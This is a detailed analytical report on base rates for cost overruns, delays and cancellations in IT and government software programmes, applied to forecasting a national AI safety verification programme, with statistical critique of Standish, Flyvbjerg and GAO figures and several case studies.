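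American officials often repeat that only 13 per cent of large government software projects succeed. The claim spread through the *Federal Field Guide*, published in 2020 by 18F, a technology consultancy inside the US government. A footnote explains that the figure is the share of projects worth at least $6 million in Europe and the United States that finished satisfactorily, on time and within budget, according to the CHAOS database. The *De-risking Guide*, a later version, cites Standish's 2015 Haze report as the source. Johnson and Mulder's reference list identifies that report as *Rethinking the Public Spending on IT Projects*, by Mulder and Kontakos.

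The claim therefore rests on the same private database and the same one-sided test as the other Standish figures. 18F's footnote doesn't give the number of projects or specify that they all belonged to governments. Governments may not be the main reason for the low rate. In the 2015 CHAOS report, 11 per cent of large projects and 6 per cent of the largest succeeded across all sectors, compared with 21 per cent of government projects of all sizes.

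Other versions of the figure are in circulation. Brookings' *Doomed* puts the success rate of federal projects with labour costs over $10 million at 6.4 per cent, but according to CIO, Standish calculated that figure from 3,555 commercial and government projects. Jaquith (2025), in *Reducing IT Project Risk*, gave Michigan legislators a figure of 11 per cent and linked to the Brookings article. OpenCommons wrongly turned the 13 per cent into a cancellation rate of 87 per cent. The other 87 per cent of projects missed at least one of three targets by an unknown amount, and many may have delivered useful software.

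### A better cancellation rate

A forecast for a safety programme also needs a cancellation rate, and the best starting point is *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (El Emam and Koru, 2008). El Emam and Koru surveyed IT departments around the world in 2005 and 2007, and published their questions and sample sizes. They concluded that most projects deliver and that talk of a software crisis is perhaps exaggerated, although the overall failure rate was high for an applied discipline.

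Two other surveys give a sense of the range. Sauer, Gemino and Reich (2007) asked British project managers about 412 projects. McManus and Wood-Harper's *A study in project failure*, published by BCS, examined 214 information systems projects in the European Union.

| Survey | Projects | Cancelled or abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| El Emam and Koru, 2005 | 232 | 16% |
| El Emam and Koru, 2007 | 156 | 12% |
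| Sauer, Gemino and Reich, 2007 | 412 | 9% |
| McManus and Wood-Harper, 1998–2005 | 214 | 24% |

Pooling El Emam and Koru's two surveys gives 54 cancellations in 388 projects, or 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 18 per cent. That interval covers only sampling error, and the rates from the other two surveys fall outside it, so differences in who answered and what counted as a project matter more than sampling error. The 9 per cent figure may be low because the respondents were unusually experienced, having managed projects for nine years on average, according to Vinson's *How many of your IT projects fail* (2007).

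ESJ's *Study finds quality improvement projects have lower failure rate* (2005) reported that 44 per cent of organisations had abandoned at least one software project in three years. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of projects cancelled, which depends on how many projects each organisation ran. The cancellation rate would be just under 6 per cent if each ran ten projects, and almost 18 per cent if each ran three.

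A reasonable forecast would start from 14 per cent and check how much the answer changes at 24 per cent. The higher figure deserves serious attention because a national safety programme is larger than most of the projects in these surveys, and large projects probably fail more often even if Standish's exact percentages are unreliable. In McManus and Wood-Harper's data, 46 of the 51 abandoned projects ended before testing began, 28 of them during design, so the chance of cancellation should fall as a programme progresses.

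These rates include only projects that were abandoned completely. Safeguarded AI lost its machine-learning part but continued, so none of these surveys would count it as abandoned. A forecaster who uses the 14 per cent rate therefore has to estimate partial cancellations separately, as scope shortfall.

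## How cost overruns in IT projects are distributed

Most IT projects cost about what their planners expected, but roughly one in ten costs more than twice as much. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) collected ratios of actual to expected cost for 4,677 projects. The projects that more than doubled in cost account for about half of the average ratio, so the average depends on a few hundred projects. Members of the same research group have disagreed, sometimes within a single paper, about whether IT projects have an average overrun at all.

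### The projects in the 2022 study

The team gathered records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 in 66 countries, with a total cost of $56.5 billion in 2015 prices. Just under half came from US federal agencies, which must report estimated and actual costs to the White House budget office. The team obtained those reports through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 firms, including consultancies and software suppliers that provided records of their work for many clients. The records included both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 projects.

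The baseline is the estimate in the final business case. These estimates often included a contingency of up to 15 per cent, so a ratio of 1.0 can mean that a project used up its contingency.

| | All projects | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with a cost ratio | 4,677 | 1,748 | 2,759 |
| Median ratio | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mean ratio | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Largest ratio | 280 | 280 | 240 |
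| Median estimated cost | $0.7 million | $0.4 million | $1.7 million |

(The sector of the other 170 projects is unknown.)

Public and private projects had nearly the same median overrun, and the team found no statistically significant difference between the tails of the federal and company data. The mean overruns were further apart, at 110 per cent for public projects and 40 per cent for private ones, but the private mean is sensitive to a single project. The project with the largest ratio of cost to budget was a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Removing it would lower the private mean ratio from 1.4 to about 1.24, although it accounts for less than a thousandth of one per cent of the money in the study.

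Other researchers have found the same gap between median and mean. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that Eveleens and Verhoef studied one organisation with 867 projects, where the median cost was 38 per cent under forecast and the mean was 286 per cent over. At a second organisation, the median was 2 per cent under and the mean 16 per cent over. *How to identify risky IT projects*, a set of slides by Jørgensen of Norway's Simula Research Laboratory, describes a typical distribution in which the largest tenth of overruns makes up half of the total overrun. It also describes a project in which more than half of the tasks took less effort than estimated, but the total estimate was still 15 per cent too low because a few tasks went badly wrong.

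The 2022 paper put 26.5 per cent of its observations above a ratio of 2.0, but this is a share of the projects that went over their estimate, not of all projects. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing counts: 1,870 projects had ratios above 1.0, and 495 of those had ratios above 2.0. Out of all 4,677 projects, 40 per cent went over their estimate and 10.6 per cent more than doubled it. A forecaster who used 26.5 per cent as the base rate for doubling would overstate the risk by a factor of 2.5.

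### The power law above twice the budget

On a power-law curve, multiplying the size of an overrun by a given factor divides its probability by the same amount, however large the overrun already is. On a normal curve, the probability of large overruns falls much faster. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's sample for *Double Whammy*, 77 per cent of projects finished between 30 per cent under and 48 per cent over budget, and their ratios of actual to budgeted cost fitted a normal curve with a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If that curve described every project, a cost of twice the budget would be more than six standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one project in ten billion would reach it.

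In the 2022 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote the power law as a probability density:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha - 1}{x_0}\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad x > x_0$$

Here *x* is the overrun ratio, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the point where the power law begins, and *α* sets how quickly the curve falls. The team first started the curve at 1.0 and got an *α* of 3.2. It then tried every possible starting point and chose 2.0, where the fitted curve was closest to the data and *α* was 2.3. Two tests of the fit gave *p*-values of 0.18 and 0.27, so the data above 2.0 were not detectably different from a power law. This is fairly weak evidence for a power law, because other curves might pass the same tests.

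The density becomes more useful when converted into the chance of exceeding a given ratio. For projects that have already doubled, integrating from *x* upwards gives

$$P(X > x \mid X > 2) = \int_x^\infty 0.65\left(\frac{t}{2}\right)^{-2.3} dt = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

Integration lowers the exponent by one, from 2.3 to 1.3. Multiplying by the share of all projects that doubled, 495 ÷ 4,677 = 0.106, gives the chance for a new project:

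$$P(X > x) = 0.106\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}, \qquad x \ge 2$$

| Actual cost exceeds estimate by a factor of | Calculated chance | Roughly one project in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 9 |
| 3 | 6.2% | 16 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 31 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 77 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 190 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 1,500 |

The first row is a measured frequency, and the others come from the formula. As a rough check, the formula predicts 0.8 projects above a ratio of 280 in a sample of this size, and the sample contains one, at 280.4. The fit is worse at intermediate ratios. Above a ratio of 10, the real projects lie above the fitted curve, so 1.3 per cent is probably a little low for a tenfold overrun.

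Solving the formula for *x* gives a P90 of 2.1, a P95 of 3.6 and a P99 of about 12. It can't give a P80, because P80 is below 2.0. In the data, 60 per cent of projects were at or below 1.0 and 89 per cent were at or below 2.0. A second power law through those two points puts P80 at about 1.4.

Up to P80, IT looks safer than rail, where the class of 355 projects had a P50 of 1.19 and a P80 of 1.60. At P95, IT looks riskier, since the older class of 46 rail projects had a P95 of 1.80, half the IT figure. A P80 budget therefore makes an IT project look safer than it is, because some of the 20% of outcomes above it would cost several times the budget.

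The formula also shows how much the worst projects contribute to the mean. Write *k* for the tail exponent, here 1.3. The average ratio among projects above 2.0 is

$$2 \times \frac{k}{k-1} = 2 \times \frac{1.3}{0.3} \approx 8.7$$

These projects make up 10.6 per cent of the total, so they contribute 0.106 × 8.7 ≈ 0.92 to the overall mean of 1.8, or about half. The other 89 per cent must average about 0.99, so without the projects that doubled in cost, IT planners' estimates would look almost perfectly calibrated on average.

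Small reference classes will usually include no extreme overruns. A class of 30 projects has only about a one in three chance of including a tenfold overrun. Two such classes from the same population could have very different means because only one included an overrun of that size.

### Power law or lognormal curve

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply together. It also has a long right tail, but the tail gets steadily thinner relative to a power law's, and the mean is always finite. In a study summarised in the 2022 paper, Little found that 106 software projects at one company took twice as long as estimated on average, and that the ratios fitted a lognormal curve.

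Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the lognormal on their cost data and rejected it, with *p*-values of 0.02 and 0.03. They also fitted both curves to every project above 1.0, and the power law fitted significantly better. This is decent evidence, but less decisive than the paper suggests. The direct comparison used the power law that starts at 1.0, not the one the team recommends. The curve starting at 1.0 puts the chance of a tenfold overrun at 0.25 per cent, a fifth of what the curve starting at 2.0 gives. A better fit across all projects above 1.0 doesn't show which curve is better among the extreme projects, where the difference matters most.

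Pooling groups of projects that each have a normal distribution but different spreads can also produce a false power law. For example, small projects might have less precise estimates than large ones. The team therefore split the data by size, type, duration and source. Every size group and project type had a similar heavy tail, and none of the differences in the fits was statistically significant. This makes mixing an unlikely explanation, although any finer split would leave too few extreme projects to test.

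### Whether an average overrun exists

The expression *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) grows without limit as *k* falls towards 1, and when *k* is 1 or less, the power law has an infinite mean. If *k* is 1, overruns ten times larger than some starting size are ten times rarer, so they add as much to the mean as the smaller ones. Overruns a hundred times larger add the same amount again, and so on without end. A finite sample still has an average, but it tends to rise as the sample grows instead of settling down.

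In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) compared 23 types of project and concluded that only IT had an exponent at or below 1, and so infinite risk. Percival, who writes a newsletter about government transformation, reports the exponent as 0.92 and the sample as 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT.

The two papers use *α* for different quantities. In the 2022 paper it is the exponent of the density, 2.3, and in the 2026 paper it is the tail exponent, 0.92. Subtracting one from the 2022 figure gives a tail exponent of 1.3, which is much closer to 0.92 but on the other side of 1.

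*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 projects, 92 per cent of them from public agencies, and found an average overrun of 27 per cent. One-sixth of the projects overran by an average of 200 per cent. *Double Whammy* analyses the same number of projects in more detail and puts the exponent at 2.1 for projects more than 48 per cent over budget. This is a tail exponent, so it implies a much thinner tail than the 2022 figure of 2.3. The average overrun for those projects was 197 per cent, which is consistent with the roughly 183 per cent that a tail exponent of 2.1 predicts.

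The next table shows how a forecast changes with the exponent. All three rows assume that 10.6 per cent of projects exceed a ratio of 2.0.

| Tail exponent | Source | Chance of exceeding 10× | Chance of exceeding 100× | Average ratio of projects above 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013 | 0.4% | 0.003% | 3.8 |
| 1.3 | Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2022 | 1.3% | 0.07% | 8.7 |
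| 0.92 | Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2026 | 2.4% | 0.3% | Infinite |

IT projects probably did not become so much riskier between the studies. The two samples look almost alike in other respects, with 40 per cent of projects going over budget in the 2022 sample and 41 per cent in the 2026 sample. According to Percival, 18 per cent of the IT projects in the newer sample overran by more than half, and their average overrun was 453 per cent. If the remaining projects cost slightly less than estimated on average, the overall mean would be about 1.8 times the estimate, the same as in 2022.

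The difference probably has more to do with where the fitted tail begins. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues started the tail of their 2022 curve anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8, the tail exponent fell below 1. They therefore describe the mean as finite when presenting the main fit, but conclude in the discussion that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist.

The second conclusion goes further than the data allow. Whether a mean exists depends on the very end of the tail, so a low exponent in a middle range can't establish whether there is one. The sample also has few projects with very large overruns. The main fit implies about 95 projects above a ratio of 7.1 and fewer than 30 above 18.8, though the true numbers are probably somewhat higher. The standard error of a tail exponent is roughly *k* divided by the square root of the number of projects, or about 0.1 for a hundred projects,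 so a sample of that size can't distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. If an exponent of 0.92 had applied to all ratios above 2.0, the 2022 sample should have contained about five projects with ratios above 280, but it contained one.

It is also uncertain whether the mean is finite. When the team repeatedly resampled its data and let the tail's starting point vary, the tail exponent averaged 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. That average is less than two standard deviations above 1, and the mean is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less. Moving the exponent one standard deviation up or down from the average would give an overall mean ratio of about 1.5 or 2.5, respectively. The mean is probably finite but poorly known, so a budget based on 1.8 has much less support than a sample of 4,677 projects seems to provide.

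The tail exponent matters a lot to a funder who pays whatever projects end up costing. Dividing money among independent projects normally protects against disaster, because one bad result is a small part of the total. Suppose a funder splits one large project into ten independent ones of equal size. With a tail exponent of 1.3, the chance that the total overruns by some very large factor falls by about half. With an exponent of 0.92, that chance rises by about a fifth, because the funder now has ten chances of an overrun big enough to dominate the total cost.

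A funder with a fixed budget has much less reason to care. At an overrun ratio of *r* the funder gets about 1/*r* of the promised work, and that share has a finite average even if *r* does not. For projects above 2.0 it is

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{X}\,\middle|\, X>2\right] = \frac{k}{2(k+1)}$$

which comes to 28 per cent when *k* is 1.3 and 24 per cent when *k* is 0.92. A programme such as Safeguarded AI therefore faces nearly the same expected loss of scope on either view. What matters more to its funder is the 10.6 per cent chance of landing in the tail, which the team measured directly.

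Schedules also have thinner tails than costs. In the 2022 study, the 962 projects with both planned and actual durations had a tail exponent of 2.3, high enough for the mean and variance to be finite. The 158 projects with recorded hours of work had a tail exponent of 1.6. This agrees with the 2011 article, in which the sixth of projects that overran their budgets by an average of 200 per cent overran their schedules by only about 70 per cent. Presumably a project in trouble can hire more people or pay more suppliers at once, so its spending can grow faster than its schedule.

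*Double Whammy* also offers a rule for predicting the final overrun of a project under way, but forecasters should ignore it. For a project 20 per cent over budget at the halfway point, the paper recommends raising 20 to the power of 2.1 and expecting a final overrun of 540 per cent. The result depends on the units. Writing the same overrun as 0.2 gives a final overrun of about 3 per cent. The exponent also describes how overruns vary between projects, not how one project's overrun grows over time.

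### Chain reactions as a possible cause

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns come from chain reactions. The parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can force changes in several others. If the parts are closely connected, those changes can spread through the whole system.

They tested the idea with a simulated system of 300 components, each of which should cost one unit. Half of the components had no connections through which a problem could spread, most of the others had between one and five, and two hubs had 25 and 75. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units. It then passed the same overrun to every connected component, then to the components connected to those, and so on. The total costs followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, not far from the 1.3 in the real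 data.

The resemblance is weaker than it sounds, because the simulated power law starts at 28.7 times the budget and the real one starts at 2.0. About one in six simulated projects fell in that simulated tail, but under the curve fitted to real projects, only about one in 300 would exceed 28.7. The team also took the 280-unit maximum from the worst real project, which built extreme overruns into the simulation's components. The team acknowledges that it has not tested the mechanism empirically, but suggests that managers' interventions may do little to contain overruns, because a simulation without interventions gave results comparable to the real data. The two tails differ too much to support that inference.

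Better evidence that problems spread through connections comes from project schedules. *Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) studied 77 real projects with combined budgets of more than $10 billion. Managers usually watch the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finishing date, but the study found that this path contains a smaller share of tasks as schedules grow. The number of delayed tasks was consistent with percolation theory, which describes how something spreads through a network, so delays were not confined to the critical path. Vazquez still holds this view in *Local network growth* (2026). In a safety toolkit where the proof checker, the user interface and every application depend on one language specification, delays to the specification would spread through those dependencies.

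Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, went further and derived a formula for the delay of a whole project from 118 construction schedules and a model of how individual tasks slip. The chance that the delay stays below *z* is

$$G(z) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{z_c}{z}\right)^{1/s}\right]$$

where *z<sub>c</sub>* is the typical delay. For lognormal task delays, Vazquez gets *s* = 1. For long delays, the chance of exceeding *z* is then about *z<sub>c</sub>*/*z*, a tail exponent of exactly 1, on the border of an infinite mean. This would be striking independent support for the 2026 result if the model were realistic. But when Vazquez applied it to the real schedules, it gave most projects a 95 per cent chance of finishing roughly ten years late or worse, which is hard to believe of ordinary construction. Standard extreme-value theory also gives the largest of many lognormal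 delays a thinner tail than this formula does. The derivation makes heavy tails more plausible as a result of connected tasks, but it shouldn't decide the exponent.

### How far the figures apply

No independent team seems to have published a critique of the 2022 power-law fit or repeated it on new data. The three main studies come from overlapping teams, and at least the first two rely heavily on the same kind of US federal budget form, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also count extreme projects differently. The "one in six" of 2011 refers to overruns above 48 per cent, and the 18 per cent of 2026 refers to overruns above 50 per cent. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) also reported 18 per cent, but for a separate public-sector sample and with a threshold of 25 per cent.

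The sample was largely self-selected. The 2022 team approached 367 firms, and 29 (8 per cent) took part. It accepted only firms that formally recorded both estimates and results, and such firms may well manage projects better than others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore think the true distribution is worse than the one they measured. They are probably right, although a firm might also have joined because it had suffered a disaster and wanted to understand it.

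Terminated projects are missing too, because organisations rarely record a final result for them. If the 14 per cent cancellation rate from El Emam and Koru's surveys applied, only about 52 per cent of projects started would finish within their estimates, compared with 60 per cent of those that finished. Cancellation could also make the cost tail look thinner than it is, since organisations are likely to cancel a project heading for ten times its budget.

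The hardest difference to judge is size. Half of the projects had estimates of $0.7 million or less, about a hundredth of the budget of Safeguarded AI. Tiny budgets can produce enormous ratios, as in the $1,500 workflow job, because one unexpected task may cost many times the original plan. Vazquez raises a related objection about time. Reference class forecasters divide a delay by the planned duration, which assumes that typical delays grow in proportion to planned duration, and he knows of no argument for this assumption. If it is false, pooling the ratios of short and long projects will give misleading forecasts for both.

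When the team divided the 2022 projects into thirds by estimated cost, all three groups had similar heavy tails, so small budgets alone don't explain the result. The most expensive private project cost $8.7 billion, about 15 per cent of all the spending in the study, and no private project in the sample had an estimate above $216 million. Unless its estimate is missing or its record contains an error, that project cost at least 40 times its estimate. But most projects in even the largest third were much smaller than a national safety programme, and the groups had too few extreme cases to rule out a difference between them. The 10.6 per cent chance of doubling was measured on finished IT projects, most of them small, so applying it to a £60 million programme assumes that size makes no difference. Larger government programmes are the obvious place to check that assumption.

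## Cost and schedule records of government IT programmes

Most of the IT projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied in 2022 were far smaller than a national safety programme, but records of big government programmes are only a partly better guide. Large overruns are common but not typical, and official figures often measure them from the wrong starting point. In September 2025, for example, 18 of 19 major programmes at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were meeting their cost and schedule goals, but 15 of the 19 had changed those goals at least once.

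### The 1,355 public-sector projects

For *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg assembled 1,355 public-sector IT projects from auditors' reports, public bodies' documents and freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments. The projects lasted 35 months on average. Their average size was $130 million, which the paper calls actual spending in its abstract and initial budget in its text.

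Their main findings are that the typical project had no cost overrun and took 24 per cent longer than planned, and that 18 per cent of projects went more than 25 per cent over budget. The abstract describes the 24 per cent as an average, but it comes from a table of medians and applies only to a group of "normal" projects:

| Group | Share of projects | Median cost overrun | Median schedule overrun |
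|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25% over budget | 18% | +130% | +41% |
| Normal | 31% | 0% | +24% |
| "Starved" (budget cut) | 51% | −75% | Not given |

The 24 per cent figure is a median for fewer than a third of the projects, so it shouldn't serve as the expected delay for a new project. In *Double Whammy*, their companion study of 1,471 projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found a mean schedule overrun of 55 per cent.

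The bottom row of the table is odd. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that the groups cover the whole sample. If so, the median project finished far below its budget, not on it. But *Double Whammy* reports that only 6 per cent of projects finished more than 30 per cent under budget, and the two samples are probably almost the same, since 92 per cent of the 1,471 projects (about 1,353) were public. Perhaps the 51 per cent includes any project that lost funding in the previous four years, whatever its final cost.

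If half of the projects really were starved of funds, the rate of large overruns among the rest was 18 ÷ 49, or 37 per cent, which matters to a funder who has promised not to cut the budget. The 18 per cent figure is better supported, because *Double Whammy* reports a similar share of projects (17 per cent) above a higher threshold of 48 per cent, but 37 per cent is a useful pessimistic alternative.

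The average project size of $130 million is also misleading. *Double Whammy* reports a mean planned cost of $122 million but a median of $3.3 million. The public-sector sample is presumably just as skewed, so most of its projects were probably much smaller than Safeguarded AI.

The way the team built the larger sample could bias the results in either direction. US federal projects made up 1,180 of the 1,471, and the team treated each one as finished once it had spent 90 per cent of its budget. Some of them probably ran into more trouble afterwards. Another 149 projects came from the reports of national auditors, who tend to investigate programmes already in difficulty.

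The average cost overrun rose by 4.2 percentage points with each additional year of project length, so a five-year project would average about eight points more than a three-year one. Longer projects may also be larger and more complicated, so splitting a programme in two would not necessarily reduce the overrun by that much. The estimate is probably also unstable, because a few extreme projects can move any average in this data.

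A verification toolkit is closest to what the study calls bespoke software, where 18 per cent of projects went more than 25 per cent over budget, the same as in the whole sample. Standard software did worse, at 24 or 26 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Projects whose staff described them as unique were three times as likely to have a large overrun. The builders of a new kind of safety tool have better grounds than most for calling it unique, but that is little reason to think their risk of an overrun is lower.

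### What government auditors count

In its *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 19 major programmes with approved baselines. Most were expected to cost at least $300 million over their lifetimes. Projected costs rose by $11.4 billion, or 26 per cent, between the first approved baseline and the latest one. Eleven programmes had revised their baselines three or more times.

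Only four programmes had never revised a baseline, and all four had set their first one in 2023 or later. Whether a programme of this size has rebaselined seems to depend mostly on its age, so a forecaster who measures from the latest baseline will find almost no overruns.

The 26 per cent is also an imperfect measure of IT cost overruns. Many of the programmes buy ships and aircraft, and about $7.5 billion of the increase came from two programmes that grew mainly because officials added to them: a cybersecurity programme gained new functions, and a class of ships went from eight vessels to 11. Without that $7.5 billion, the increase would be roughly 9 per cent. But some of the added work may have been necessary from the start and missing from the original plan, so excluding all of it could understate the overrun.

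The IT programmes on the list have mixed schedules:

| Programme | First baseline | Original date for full capability | Current or actual date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (network security) | 2013 | June 2018 | September 2026 | +99 months |
| Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology (biometric database) | 2016 | September 2021 | September 2027 | +72 months |
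| Next Generation Network Priority Services, phase 1, second increment (emergency communications) | 2011 | December 2019 | December 2022 | +35 months |
| Integrated Public Alert and Warning System | 2011 | September 2024 | December 2026 | +27 months |
| Biometric Entry-Exit, airports | 2018 | September 2021 | July 2021 | −2 months |

Measured from the middle of the baseline year, the first two programmes have schedule ratios of about 2.7 and 2.2. The network security programme gained new functions. Officials blamed the biometric database's delay on late contract awards, technical problems and a risky design.

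GAO's other recent reports are harder to use. *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 business systems at the Department of Defense. Twelve programmes reported cost increases since January 2023, with a median of $173.5 million, and seven reported delays, with a median of 15 months. These figures come from the programmes' own answers to a questionnaire and exclude earlier changes, so they can't be converted into overrun ratios. Four programmes expected to rebaseline, including a navy maintenance system that had lost $340 million of funding, which would look like good cost control in a table of spending. *Mission-Critical Information Technology* (2025) profiles 16 important acquisitions that will cost at least $51.7 billion in total, but its summary gives no count of overruns. In an earlier review of 16 such acquisitions, GAO found that 11 had rebaselined during development.

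The annual report on major projects from Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) instead rates how likely each project is to meet its objectives on time and on budget from where it stands now. The official in charge of a project supplies its rating unless NISTA has recently reviewed or supported the project. In March 2026 the report listed 189 projects, of which 29 were green, 109 amber, 34 red and 17 exempt. Only 22 were IT projects, with an average whole-life cost of about £1.9 billion, more than 30 times the budget of Safeguarded AI.

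These ratings are forecasts against the current plan, so they can improve when a project adopts an easier one. Making Tax Digital, a programme to digitise the British tax system, was originally budgeted at £226 million and due to finish in 2020. According to Computer Weekly, its estimated cost is now more than £1.3 billion, nearly six times the original figure, and its end date is 2030. It has an amber rating, and officials describe it as "on track", which is true relative to the latest plan but not the original one.

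NISTA's list of departures is more informative. Of the 42 projects that left the portfolio in a year, 26 were reported to have delivered their objectives, seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion and one was replaced by another project. Of the 33 that either delivered or closed early, 21 per cent closed early, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 38 per cent. That interval includes both the 14 per cent cancellation rate from El Emam and Koru's surveys and the 24 per cent rate found in the European Union. However, NISTA's list covers roads and weapons as well as software, and the projects counted as delivered may have been late or over budget.

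The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) usually investigates individual programmes in depth, but Data Center Dynamics' *UK National Audit Office report outlines issues with govt cloud contracts* describes an NAO assessment of five digital programmes that found £3 billion of extra costs and 29 years of combined delay. If all 29 years belong to those five, they were nearly six years late on average. But five programmes selected by auditors can't show how late such programmes usually are.

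| Source | What it measures | What happens when a programme rebaselines |
|---|---|---|
| GAO on DHS | Change from first approved baseline to latest | The original overrun remains visible |
| GAO on defence | Changes reported since January 2023 | Earlier overruns disappear |
| NISTA | Likelihood of meeting the current plan | The rating can improve |
| NAO, reported by Data Center Dynamics | Extra cost and delay in five programmes | The cost of resetting a programme counts as an increase |

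### Four cases

In 2000 the FBI planned a modernisation programme called Trilogy, at an estimated cost of $380 million. One part was the Virtual Case File, software that would replace paper files for investigations. Trilogy's cost rose to $581 million, and the FBI abandoned the Virtual Case File in 2005 after spending about $170 million on it. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed poorly defined requirements, weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and constant changes of management. Five chief information officers, some of them acting, and ten project managers worked on Trilogy in about three years.

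The FBI tried again in 2006 with Sentinel, which it expected to cost $425 million and to finish in December 2009. By the summer of 2010 it had spent $405 million and had only two of the four planned phases. Outside reviewers estimated that finishing under the existing approach would take another six years and at least $351 million. The FBI instead took over from the main contractor, cut the team and built the rest in short cycles. Sentinel went live in July 2012 within a revised budget of $451 million. Measured from 2006, it had a cost ratio of about 1.06 and a schedule ratio of 1.7. A later audit put the total budget at about $551 million, but that included further operation and maintenance.

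HealthCare.gov, the website on which Americans buy health insurance, opened on its legal deadline of 1 October 2013, before it was ready, and failed immediately. Two months later the government said that it worked for most users, but online enrolment for small businesses slipped by about a year. The agency in charge initially committed $56 million to the contract for the central marketplace system. By February 2014 it had committed $209 million, 3.7 times as much. Congress's auditors mainly blamed changing requirements, made worse by poor oversight.

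**England's National Programme for IT.** The government started this programme in 2002 to give the National Health Service shared electronic records. In 2006 auditors put its total cost at £12.4 billion. The government announced in 2011 that it was dismantling the programme, and by 2013 the forecast cost was £9.8 billion. The ratio of the 2013 figure to the 2006 figure is about 0.8, before adjusting for inflation. The programme cost less than forecast because hospitals never received many of the promised record systems. The ratio is above 4 if the baseline is the £2.3 billion announced in 2002, but that money was only for the first three years. Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts criticised the health department for failing to consult doctors and other health workers at the start.

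**National Savings and Investments.** NS&I, Britain's state-owned savings bank, began replacing its single outsourcing contract in 2020. It planned to award five new contracts and move most services to them by March 2024, but none of the new services was running by then. The NAO's *UK government savings bank must develop improved delivery plan* reports a four-year delay and an increase in total costs from £1.7 billion to £3 billion, a ratio of about 1.8. Both totals include running costs and the old contract, so much of the increase may be the cost of keeping old systems going.

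The Committee of Public Accounts' *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026) reports that NS&I still had no agreed overall plan after five years. A draft from late 2025 pointed to completion after March 2028, and NS&I acknowledged that it might extend the old contract to as late as 2031. The NAO had identified four causes: NS&I did not understand the system it was replacing, had no integrated plan, lacked the necessary skills, and awarded contracts before it knew how the parts depended on one another. The original timetable also left no time for testing or contingency.

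NS&I's transformation programme is a good example of why programmes shouldn't rate themselves. The government's projects authority rated it red in 2022–23 and 2023–24, which means that successful delivery "appears to be unachievable", according to the NAO's *National Savings & Investments’ Business Transformation Programme* (2025). NS&I's own rating remained amber until March 2024, when the programme had been due to finish.

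| Programme | Early estimate | Final or latest cost | Cost ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trilogy, including the Virtual Case File | $380 million | $581 million | 1.5 | Case File never delivered |
| Sentinel | $425 million | $451 million | 1.1 | 2.5 years |
| HealthCare.gov marketplace system | $56 million | $209 million | 3.7 | Two months for most users |
| National Programme for IT | £12.4 billion | £9.8 billion | 0.8 | Never completed |
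| NS&I | £1.7 billion | £3.0 billion | 1.8 | At least 4 years |

If these programmes were ranked by cost ratio, the National Programme for IT would come first and Sentinel second. Only Sentinel delivered what its sponsors wanted for close to the original price, so it is the closest to a success among the programmes with comparable cost figures, although it was two and a half years late.

US border officials use Biometric Entry-Exit to confirm the identities of travellers entering and leaving the country. The airport part of the system reached full capability two months before the original date. The seaport part appears to have finished three months early, but this is weaker evidence because, according to GAO, the programme first set a baseline for that part in September 2025, the month it finished.

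### Which causes apply to safety tools

Some of these problems could easily affect a safety programme, most obviously unclear requirements. The FBI knew what a case file was, but the builders of a verification toolkit may have to decide what "safe" means while they are writing the software. Requirements also change for good reasons, as they did when ARIA extended its toolkit from physical systems to software and hardware.

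Integration is another shared problem. NS&I awarded contracts for separate parts of a system before it understood how they fitted together. A safety programme that funds one team for the language, another for the proof checker and a third for the applications takes a similar risk. However, research teams can usually revise their interfaces more freely than suppliers with fixed contracts.

Changes of sponsor and staff can also affect cost and schedule. At DHS, eight programmes lost at least a fifth of their staff in the year to September 2025, and some officials warned that the loss of specialists threatened their schedules. A small field such as formal verification has few replacements for a lead engineer who leaves. Procurement can also take months before any work begins, as it did for the biometric database. A funder that gives grants may avoid some of this delay, but only if the schedule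 is measured from the date it approves the programme, not the date the teams sign their agreements.

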